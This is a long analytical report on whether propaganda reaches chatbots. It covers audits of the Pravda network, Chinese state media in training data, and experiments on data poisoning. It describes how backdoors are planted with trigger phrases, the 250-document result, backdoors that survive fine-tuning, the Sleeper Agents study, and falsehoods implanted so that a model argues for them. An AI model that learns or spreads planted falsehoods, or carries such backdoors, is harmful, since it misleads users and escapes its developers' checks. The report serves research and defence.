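A model that recites an article was almost certainly trained on the text, but the text may have come from another site that copied or quoted the original. A failure to recite is weaker evidence, because models mostly memorize passages that appear many times in their training data. A model trained on the Doppelgänger pages once might have learned something from them without being able to repeat a sentence. DFRLab could not run the test for Pravda because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its English pages.

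DFRLab says that training data "has already been compromised", but its audit supports only the narrower claim that state propaganda is in an archive many developers use and that one older model had memorized some of it. None of this shows that the model would repeat the RT story to someone who asked an ordinary question about Ukraine.

China's domestic media provide better evidence about commercial chatbots. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched an open training collection for passages that matched news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

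The researchers acknowledged in Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their work, that AI companies could have noticed such material and removed it. So they tested commercial models by giving them the first half of distinctive state phrases. The models completed the phrases 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as they completed ordinary web text. Official Chinese language has evidently reached these models. It got there because the government controls the national press and has published openly for years, a far larger undertaking than running a covert network of websites.

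### Less-used languages and open models

State media's share of the web varies widely by language. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched two large collections of filtered training text for pages from state-funded or state-run news outlets. These pages made up between 0.2 and 0.6 percent of each crawl in English, but 7.8 percent in Belarusian and 17.8 percent in Uyghur. The totals include editorially independent broadcasters, which supply all the state media pages in Norwegian Nynorsk, for example. Outlets under government control account for about 5 percent in Belarusian and 10 percent in Uyghur.

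A few publishers can account for this much because these languages have so little other text online. Graf and colleagues say that, for the same reason, planted text may more easily become a large part of what a model learns in such a language. No one has measured how much easier this is. The people exposed would be readers of that language, so we can infer almost nothing about the danger to English speakers from a high share in Uyghur.

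Li and colleagues found that, among English pages from state media, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025, without propagandists having to do anything. Some of this rise comes from applying 2025 labels to every year, because those labels count the US government's foreign broadcasters as controlled. With labels from 2022, the share rose from 33 to 82 percent. The jump since late 2024 came mainly from independent publishers, who blocked crawlers while controlled outlets mostly stayed open. State media as a whole remained a tiny part of the English data.

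Counting pages by outlet also misses copies on other sites. Li and colleagues attribute only 0.2 percent of Chinese pages to state media, while Waight and colleagues found 1.64 percent in a different collection. Part of the gap is probably because Waight and colleagues searched for matching wording, so they also caught state text that other sites had reprinted. If so, a developer who blocks state outlets by web address will still take in much of what they write.

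Open models may be more exposed for another reason. Some developers release only a model's weights, while others, such as the Allen Institute, also publish the data and the filters. DFRLab expects smaller developers and those who release weights to rely more on public crawls and to check them less thoroughly. Published filters let an attacker test a text in advance, but when Graf and colleagues simulated this, repeated revision did not significantly improve a planted text's chances. Published data also helps defenders, because outsiders can search it for propaganda.

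### What developers disclose about filtering

Leading developers say little in public about how they filter training data. In its system card for Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, Anthropic says it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". That description doesn't specify what the classifiers detect, which could be spam, pornography, poor writing or state propaganda. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026), published under the European Union's AI Act, gives more detail about collection. It names the company's own crawler and explains how the crawler handles paywalls and websites' requests not to be crawled.

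The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish such summaries, and OpenAI says it does. In August 2026, researchers at Trinity College Dublin assessed 39 summaries, which they found very hard to locate, and listed 20 more as missing, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. A California law has produced similarly general statements. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and lacking details of particular datasets. The companies may filter propaganda carefully without saying so, and they have a legitimate reason not to show attackers exactly what they remove, but outsiders cannot check how well they filter.

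The Latvian company Tilde has been much more specific about its model for 34 European languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report that they blocked the Pravda network and sites under EU sanctions. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted the Russian documents by topic and deleted those on geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues, about 5 percent of the total. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered state propaganda in this way.

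Deleting whole topics also removes honest writing about them, so Bergmanis and colleagues accept that their model may miss parts of Russian social and cultural life. They expect some propaganda remains and have not yet tested how much of it shows up in the model's answers.

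## What poisoned training does to a model's answers

Planted text that gets past the filters matters only if it changes what the model writes. Outsiders cannot test this on a commercial chatbot, so researchers train their own models, some with planted text and some without, and compare the answers. The comparison is much better evidence than finding propaganda in an archive, because the researchers know exactly what they added. But their models are usually far smaller than the ones people use.

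### The 250-document result

The most quoted number in this field comes from the experiment in which Anthropic and its British partners taught models to produce gibberish after a set phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times because training runs on similar data can turn out differently.

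The researchers scored the models by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. It is higher for random strings of words than for sensible prose. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the writing had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

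Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control some fixed percentage of the training data, so that larger models, which read more text, would be harder to poison. Souly and colleagues gave their main models about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest model therefore read

13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to

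250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens,

and their share of the largest model's training data was

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent.

That is about one token in 620,000. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's data, a share more than 20 times larger. The attack worked about equally well on both models, so its success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

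Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. The choice of behavior probably matters as well. Ordinary web pages almost never contain the trigger, so almost nothing in the rest of the 260 billion tokens counteracted what the poisoned documents taught the model about how to respond to it.

The researchers found a similar pattern with a second backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. They did not test whether either backdoor would survive fine-tuning. Anthropic adds that it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior. It also notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training than to make it produce gibberish.

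### Whether 250 documents could change an opinion

Many readers have drawn a broader conclusion from this experiment. DFRLab, writing about Russian propaganda, says that 250 malicious documents are enough to "compromise the answers" of very large and highly capable models. In that context, readers would naturally take this to mean that 250 articles could make a chatbot repeat the Kremlin's view of Ukraine.

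The experiment doesn't support this. The models answered normally unless the prompt contained the trigger, which made them produce gibberish, and gibberish doesn't persuade anyone. A model with 13 billion parameters is also not very large. Llama 3.1 405B, which DFRLab used for its own memorization tests, has about 31 times as many.

Opinions also differ from triggers because a model's training data usually already contains a great deal about the subject. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) measured how much this competing material matters. The researchers further trained pretrained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-known facts, such as which animal runs fastest, and varied the mix of true statements (the cheetah) and false ones (the tiger).

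| Share of statements that were false | Share of answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, and about 64% at most |

Even when half the statements were false, the models gave the false answer at most a third of the time. They might have made some of the errors in the first row anyway. The extra training also consisted entirely of statements about these facts, unlike an ordinary crawl of the web. But the experiment isolates the competition between true and false text, which the gibberish experiment left out.

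As the false share of the training data rose in this experiment, false answers replaced true ones, while the proportion of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25 to 35 percent. A user would therefore get no warning from a hesitant or muddled reply.

The effect of 250 poisoned pages depends on what else the training data contains on the subject. If the web holds a million pages about the war in Ukraine, 250 more are a tiny minority. But 250 pages might be all there is about the prankster's made-up apple. An untriggered attack is therefore closer to Souly and colleagues' experiment when its subject is obscure than when it is famous. Even then it differs from the experiment, because people have to ask about the subject before the false answer can reach them.

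A study of medical misinformation gives some reason to take small amounts of false text seriously. Researchers from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published it in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a public training collection, by replacing some of its text with false medical information. According to the hospital's summary, corrupting as little as 0.001 percent of the data made harmful medical answers significantly more likely, and standard medical tests for chatbots did not reveal the problem. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice from a US government agency, also warns that such models could endanger patients.

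That share is only about six times the one in the gibberish experiment, and the harm involved ordinary medical subjects. Such a small share probably had an effect because 0.001 percent of a whole collection can be a much larger part of its text on one medical topic. The result is a serious warning for hospitals but weaker evidence about destabilizing a population, because a wrong answer about a treatment harms the patients who act on it without changing anyone else's beliefs. Patients also often have a doctor or pharmacist who can catch the mistake.

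### What survives fine-tuning

The experiments above mostly don't test the second condition in the chain, that the effect must outlast fine-tuning. Two teams have tested it for untriggered poisoning, and their results appear to conflict.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. In the part of the experiment that used no trigger, the text planted in the pretraining data favored one side of a comparison. Half of the comparisons were between products, such as two makes of printer. The other half were factual, and the planted text always took the wrong side, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. The researchers then asked each fine-tuned model new questions about the same pairs and compared the probabilities it assigned to the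 two sides. The poisoned models consistently leaned toward the planted side.

Graf and colleagues used this design to test three pairs of rival companies (carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and vaccine makers) on models of five sizes, up to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the favored company's answer, so an unbiased model should score about 50 percent. The results for the largest and smallest models show how much fine-tuning changed the score.

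| | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

The poisoning had worked equally well on both models, but fine-tuning removed much more of its effect from the larger one. After fine-tuning, the poisoned 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favored company 54.0 percent of the time, compared with 51.3 percent for an unpoisoned version. With 20 test questions for each pair of companies, a gap that small could be mostly due to chance. When the planted text looked more like ordinary writing, no measurable effect remained in the largest model.

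The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues called an effect persistent if it left any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model, and a shift of 2.6 points might qualify. They show that fine-tuning does not necessarily erase a planted preference, while Graf and colleagues show that it can shrink one almost to nothing. The teams do disagree about how much of the preference survives and whether larger models keep less of it.

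The fine-tuning is probably part of the reason. Graf and colleagues used recent data prepared for Olmo 3, while Zhang and colleagues used older public collections of conversations. Newer data may cover more subjects or change the model more, leaving less of what it learned earlier. This is a guess, because neither team ran a comparison that varied only the fine-tuning.

The models also differed in how much training data they got for their size. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, or about 166 per parameter for the smallest and 14 for the largest. Their larger models were therefore less thoroughly trained, which could hide a trend with size. They saw no clear trend for most of their attacks. Graf and colleagues' trend isn't smooth either, as their second-largest model kept only 0.9 points.

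The amount of planted text doesn't obviously explain the disagreement, because both teams used as much as one token in every thousand. At that rate, Souly and colleagues' largest model would have trained on 260 million planted tokens, about 620 times as much text as the 250 documents, and they consider such volumes unrealistic for large models. Graf and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts, which had a weaker effect on the largest model before fine-tuning but left about the same two or three points afterwards.

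Triggered behavior may follow a different pattern. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor survived clean fine-tuning and grew stronger as model size increased from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the opposite of Graf and colleagues' trend. One possible reason is that fine-tuning constantly changes ordinary answers but seldom includes the trigger, so the backdoor stays intact.

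Poisoning that relies on a trigger does not always survive fine-tuning, however. Zhang and colleagues also planted a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests, and fine-tuning removed it. They contrast this with the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" study, in which safety training failed to remove backdoors that researchers had inserted through fine-tuning.

Commercial chatbots provide another check because they have all been extensively fine-tuned. Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each had come from, and judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China in 75.3 percent of cases. The pattern also held for questions from real users.

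State media is only one possible cause of such a gap. Censorship also removes critical writing from the Chinese web, and developers may fine-tune less carefully in Chinese than in English. To test whether state media could contribute, Waight and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 extra pretraining on material scripted or curated by the Chinese state. After 6,400 documents, nearly 80 percent of the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's. If the training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50 percent. Some of the effect carried over into other languages, especially those with similar writing systems.

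This is the best evidence that untriggered influence can reach the public. It differs from a covert attack because the state's influence came through its openly published press. In the experiment, the state material also came in a separate block of training, where it did not compete with the rest of the web. A more flattering description of a government is also a mild effect, and may contain no false statements. In *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, Hendrix (2026) reports that the researchers suspect the slant is a by-product of how companies train models rather than deliberate manipulation, though they worry that states will now try to produce it on purpose.

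### False answers and the decisions built on them

Most of these studies test a model on the exact subject of the planted text. But people also ask chatbots for summaries, plans and advice, which a false belief might influence without appearing as a direct answer. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested whether a model that has learned a falsehood also acts on it.

They took eight existing models, the largest with 48 billion parameters, and trained them further on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models in the same way on the true capitals. Then they used the models to play a guessing game. Each round has eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital is among four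 of the cities, and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits the answers. The model never sees all the cards together, and nothing in its training mentions the game.

When the researchers asked about the capitals directly, the eight models preferred the false one 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. In the game, false training made the false capital the final choice only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often, depending on the model.

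| Model | False capital preferred in direct questions | False capital chosen in the game, after true and false training | Correct choices in the game, after true and false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
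| Kimi-Linear, 48 billion | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The game's rule hides part of the damage. Only four of the seven questions distinguish the true capital from the false one, and the false card usually needs three of those four answers to win, so a model that answers inconsistently will often still end up with Paris. But the rule doesn't fully explain why the game shows less damage than the direct questions. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favored the false one 42.4 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 percent for clean models. That is a clear effect, but far below the 100 percent that the direct questions suggest. Training had made the model favor a false sentence without fully changing its other answers about France to match.

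Training on false information also caused mistakes unrelated to Berlin. Gemma 2's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but only 10.3 points of that drop came from choosing the false capital. The rest came from choosing other cities. A propagandist trying to spread one particular belief would often have produced confusion instead.

The opposite mismatch also occurred. After less false training, the smallest model still favored the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 rounds in which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one. A developer who asked only direct questions would have judged these facts undamaged.

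Retraining on the truth did not always repair the models' decisions. In one experiment, corrected models preferred the true capital at least 96.4 percent of the time but chose the right card in only 10.8 percent of rounds, slightly worse than picking at random. Clean models that had received the same correction scored 88.4 percent. The corrected models seldom went back to the false capital, but their answers to the yes-or-no questions had become almost uninformative. The loss was this severe when false statements had replaced the true ones in training. When they had appeared alongside true ones, as they would on the web, retraining restored most of the ability to choose correctly.

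Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that a model can apply a false belief to related tasks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a finished assistant with 70 billion parameters, on documents written to support one false claim at a time. One set of documents said that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, when the usual temperature is 350. The model then used the higher temperature when it wrote software for an oven, and took it into account when asked about safety rules in commercial kitchens.

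The trained model also mostly kept its false belief when the researchers had a second model spend four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing for the truth. Sometimes it tried to persuade the second model. When the researchers only instructed a model to believe something false, it often gave up the belief under the same pressure. The plausibility of the belief made a large difference, though. A model trained to believe that gravity follows the wrong mathematical law used that law in physics problems, but could recognize it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

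Slocum and colleagues' models thus acted on false beliefs much more consistently than Tian and Rizoiu's. Differences in scoring may account for part of the gap. Slocum and colleagues used another model to judge whether each response fitted the true or the false version, and left out unclear responses. Tian and Rizoiu's game turned every set of answers into a choice, even when the answers were muddled. The models, the training and the tasks differed too. Slocum and colleagues also controlled the last stage of training and could devote it to a single falsehood, which a person who publishes web pages cannot do.

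Propaganda is usually a story rather than a single fact like a capital city or a cake temperature. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook users posted claims that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had actually reported legal action against 183 people for various fire-related matters, 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions, or on unrelated text, then asked each copy for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

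Of the 36 answers given after training on the misleading posts, 15 claimed that police had arrested people for arson. Only 3 of 36 did so after training on the corrected posts, and 1 of 36 after training on the unrelated text. Most of the questions did not mention arson. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others made the same claim with 133, 18 or 13 instead.

The researchers then tested the number and the story separately by training models on passages that changed only one of them. When the passages described arrests for arson but gave the correct count of 24, 58.3 percent of answers repeated the claim about arrests. When the passages gave the inflated count of 183 but correctly described charges, no answer mentioned arrests. The story could therefore spread without the false number, and a fact-checker who searched the model's answers for "183" would have missed most of the damage.

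As training went on, the models gave the false count of 183 less often, but judgments based on their counts did not become more accurate. Replies giving exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 early in training to 3 of 48 at the end. The researchers also checked whether each reported count exceeded 50 or 100, which the true count of 24 does not. The results were wrong 78 out of 96 times early in training and 86 out of 96 times at the end. The posts do not explain all of these errors, since models trained on unrelated text were wrong 68 out of 96 times.

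This case is more relevant to the claim about populations than the capitals are, because the posts were real, the questions were ordinary and no trigger was involved. But it covers only one story, and the misleading posts made up nearly 2 percent of the extra training text, a far larger share than any single rumor has of the web. The model's answers showed no sign of an intention to mislead. It had learned a false account of the fires and repeated it when the subject came up, much as a person might after reading the same posts.

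### The distance to a manipulative assistant

An assistant would have to do more than repeat a false story to mislead, frighten or delude people in large numbers. It would have to notice which conversations gave it an opening, push in the same direction in each, choose arguments that suited the person, and avoid saying anything strange enough to raise suspicion. If it did this with one user for weeks, it would also have to stay consistent with what it had said before. None of these experiments was designed to produce such an assistant. They measured gibberish, the relative probability of two sentences, the slant of single answers, and the use of particular false facts.

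More complex behavior has also been harder to plant. When Zhang and colleagues tried to make models comply with harmful requests, the trigger often produced broken text instead of a coherent harmful answer. They suspected that their models were too weak to learn the pattern and that more capable ones might learn it. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behavior requires more poisoned data than gibberish does. Today's commercial models are much more capable than those in either experiment, so these failures don't show that the same attack would fail on them.

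A poisoned model might not need to learn manipulation, because commercial chatbots already write persuasively. One that had absorbed a false belief could argue for it skillfully without any intent to deceive. Slocum and colleagues' model did something like this when it argued back against its critic. This seems a more realistic danger than a chatbot with a hidden plan, since the planted text would have to supply only the belief. But such a model would be mistaken on only one subject, and the false belief would give it no reason to raise that subject with someone who wanted a recipe, or to exploit a user's loneliness or fear.

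The beliefs that would do the most harm may be among the hardest to plant in a model. The false beliefs that Slocum and colleagues planted were fragile when they contradicted basic knowledge, and many claims that could terrify a country, such as that its tap water is deadly, contradict much of a model's training data.

An attacker would also have little control over the result. Tian and Rizoiu trained their bushfire model on the misleading posts three times, changing only the random element. The arson story appeared in 2 of 12 answers after one run, 5 after another and 8 after the third.

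## False claims that chatbots pick up from web search

A false page can reach a chatbot's users through web search without entering its training data. The Global Disinformation Index, which assesses news sites for disinformation, gives an example in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Its testers asked Mistral Large, a French model with web search, whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Russia had not, but one answer was a plain yes that cited the Russian Ministry of Defense. Russian state media had reported the ministry's claim on July 19, 2026, almost certainly too late for the model to have learned it in training.

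### How search carries a falsehood

A chatbot that searches the web bases its answer partly on the pages it finds. If the search finds nothing reliable, the chatbot may repeat a weak source without a warning. When asked about Volnoye, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 found only Russian state media quoting the ministry, but it told the user it could not find independent confirmation. Mistral's answers to the same question varied widely over eight attempts, from "There is no evidence" to a statement of settled fact.

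An operator can correct a bad answer quickly because the model's weights stay the same. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, puts AI-written summaries above some results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that Bing stopped producing summaries for several searches after journalists showed Microsoft that the summaries had failed.

Blocking a whole site does not always remove the falsehood, however. To test a blocklist as a possible solution, GDI compared 34 of Claude's answers with matching answers produced while 191 sites were blocked. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the blocklist, and for only one with it. Yet 10 answers agreed with the disputed claim in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the blocklist clearly did not solve the problem. Other sites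 may have carried the same claims. Blocking is most likely to work when a falsehood appears on only one site.

Operators also have to choose to block a source. The European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2026 Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still gave users access to material from Russian outlets under EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

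### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to fill search results with such material is the Pravda network. VIGINUM, the French government service that tracks foreign information operations, described five of the network's sites in February 2024. All five targeted European countries, and they had posted more than 150,000 articles between them in under three months. A year later the American Sunlight Project counted 97 sites aimed at countries, language groups, organizations such as NATO, and individual leaders such as Emmanuel Macron. A site for Syria appeared shortly after the fall of Bashar al-Assad. The sites take their articles from Russian news outlets and pro-Russian Telegram channels.

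The network's output is usually given as 3.6 million articles a year. The American Sunlight Project based this figure on ten randomly chosen sites, which it watched for 48 hours each in January and February 2025. They averaged 213.4 articles, so for the whole network

213.4 × 97 ≈ 20,700 articles every two days,

or about 3.8 million a year. The project's own total is slightly lower. A single Serbian-language site supplied more than half the articles in the sample, so a different ten sites could have given a very different answer. The project believes the true number is higher, because the sample missed some of the busiest sites. The one aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in two days.

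NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, popularized a much stronger version of this estimate. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) states that 3.6 million articles from 2024 "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". The estimate is based on a few days in 2025 and measures how many articles were published. Nobody has shown that more than a tiny fraction of them influenced a chatbot's answer.

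Hardly anyone seems to read the sites. The average visit to the American site lasted 29 seconds. The American Sunlight Project found 67 Telegram channels linked from the network's home pages, and half of them had eight subscribers or fewer. The 12 working accounts on X averaged 24 followers. The small audience and the sites' clumsy design are the main evidence that the network is meant to be read by software.

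The project also points to the network's timing, saying it was created in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. But a footnote in the same report dates the founding to early 2022. If that date is right, the network cannot have begun as a response to ChatGPT, although its operators could have changed their aims later.

The Pravda network may have reasons other than influencing chatbots to publish so much for so few readers. People are more inclined to believe a claim they have met several times (the illusory truth effect), and dozens of sites make a claim look widely reported. People also reach the articles through links on other sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found 919 outside websites that had linked to Pravda articles between July 2024 and July 2025. It suggests that researchers and writers come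 across the articles when they search for subjects of interest to Russia. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), DFRLab found links on Wikipedia and in Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to posts. Publishing in volume may also help the network justify its budget, since Kremlin propagandists often exaggerate their influence for that purpose. Chatbots are probably part of the intended audience, but the evidence doesn't show that they are the only or original audience.

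### Two audits with different answers

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33 percent of their answers. They debunked the claims in 48.2 percent and gave no clear verdict in 18.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. The Daily Declaration's *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda in AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that seven of the ten cited Pravda articles as sources.

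Seven months later Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reported much lower numbers in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. Because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, they asked each one four times in Manchester and four times in Bern:

4 chatbots × 2 cities × 4 repetitions × 13 questions = 416 answers.

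Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported the false claim, and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the citation to support a falsehood. Most of the others said the claim was unverified or linked it to a disinformation campaign, but about a third of them presented the Pravda page as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one told the user that the site itself was a source of disinformation.

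The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap between the audits. Some of NewsGuard's questions began with "Why did" and presupposed the false claim. Alyukov and colleagues tested five of NewsGuard's claims with neutral questions, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and required a yes or no before any explanation. A chatbot can answer "no" to such a question more easily than it can reject the premise of a "why" question. A researcher who had run a separate audit described a similar pattern at an event held by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (transcript in *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools*, 2026). In that audit, the share of citations going to Russian propaganda rose at each step from neutral questions to malicious ones.

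The audits also differed in what they counted. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as supporting disinformation only if the chatbot confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of lumping such answers together with ones that mentioned a claim only to flag it. NewsGuard reported debunkings separately, at 48.2 percent, which suggests that it did distinguish the two, at least in clear cases. But unlike Alyukov and colleagues, NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its coding rules, so outsiders cannot check how it classified borderline answers.

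Timing may also have improved the results for the five borrowed claims. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on April 22, 2025, nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard's report appeared. By then the chatbots could find NewsGuard's debunking when they searched, and the companies had had time to fix the embarrassing answers.

The Harvard audit is easier to check, but it is no better as an estimate of how often chatbots repeat propaganda in general. It used 13 questions, and asking each one 32 times measures how consistent the answers are but doesn't cover more subjects. A different set of 13 questions could easily have produced a rate of 2 percent or 15 percent.

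In the study, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood, but it never cited a Pravda site. At most four of the 21 answers visibly relied on the Pravda network. The rest may have come from other websites, from training, or from the model guessing. Finding that a chatbot repeats a Russian claim therefore does not show that the chatbot got it from the Pravda network.

### Grooming or data voids

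Alyukov and colleagues argue that the main problem is data voids, a term from search engine research for topics with so little reliable coverage that poor sources dominate the results. They reason that if LLM grooming had worked, Pravda citations should have turned up across all kinds of questions. To check, they sorted their questions into three groups.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
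|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure claims found only in pro-Kremlin sources | 160 | 20 (13%) |

This is good evidence that the network has not changed what chatbots say about the war in general. None of Pravda's articles appeared for claims that newspapers had covered thoroughly.

The pattern in the table is weaker evidence against grooming through search. A large volume of propaganda would be most visible on subjects where nothing competes with it, so grooming and data voids both predict this pattern. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western press has covered the subject. However, a network that copies everything will also fill some voids without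 targeting them. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an ISD investigation, describes grooming and data voids as parts of one tactic, in which a state tries to influence chatbots where legitimate sources are few.

The dispute is partly about whether to blame grooming, which is something a publisher does, or data voids, which are the conditions under which grooming might work. The conditions matter more when assessing the danger to a whole population, because they limit the propagandist to subjects that few other people write about.

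All four chatbots were asked the same questions and faced the same lack of good coverage, yet Copilot cited Pravda in 28 of its 104 answers, Grok-2 in six, and ChatGPT and Gemini in none. Data voids alone cannot explain this difference. It must come largely from how each company's product searches, ranks sources and selects what to cite, which the company can change.

Better coverage should also help. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers tested models on false stories that had received little credible coverage. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the models rejected 93 percent of the stories that a certified fact-checker had examined and 76 percent of those that none had. The fact-checks may not explain the whole difference, because fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which other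 journalists are also more likely to have covered.

A made-up disease is a data void because no honest source has written about it. In 2024 a Swedish team invented a disease called bixonimania, and *Nature* reported in April 2026 that chatbots had described it as real. Misleading the chatbots did not require a state or a network of websites.

The chatbots' answers alone are not enough to tell whether the claim came from search or training. Asking the same model with search switched off would help to distinguish the two. If the claim came from search, the chatbots can now also find articles that expose the hoax. How many people such a hoax could mislead depends on whether chatbots suggest the disease to someone who describes symptoms or mention it only when a user types its name.

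### Audits from 2026

In July 2026, NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard on a test that avoids several of the earlier problems. NewsGuard supplied 15 recent falsehoods spread by Russia, China or Iran, and the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and published the rules for judging the 180 answers. That month, the British think tank Demos reported on 3,000 answers from five models. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports testing claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organization created by Yevgeny Prigozhin and sanctioned by the EU. GDI followed in October with questions built from known data voids.

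| Audit | Claims tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Falsehoods spread by Pravda | 33% repeated |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Broad and obscure Kremlin claims | 5% supported |
| NPR, July 2026 | Recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods | 7% left wholly unchallenged, about 75% debunked |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one Russian organization | About 17% supported or amplified, 52% rebutted |
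| GDI, October 2026 | Disputed or false claims in data voids | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated |

The rates do not form a trend, because each audit asked about different claims and defined failure differently. GDI's figure is the highest partly because it counted any answer that repeated a claim, including those that went on to warn the user or contradict it. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28 percent and Mistral in 48 percent. As a share of all the answers, that is

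0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20 percent for Claude, and 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34 percent for Mistral.

These are still poor results, but GDI had deliberately chosen subjects on which there was little or no mainstream coverage.

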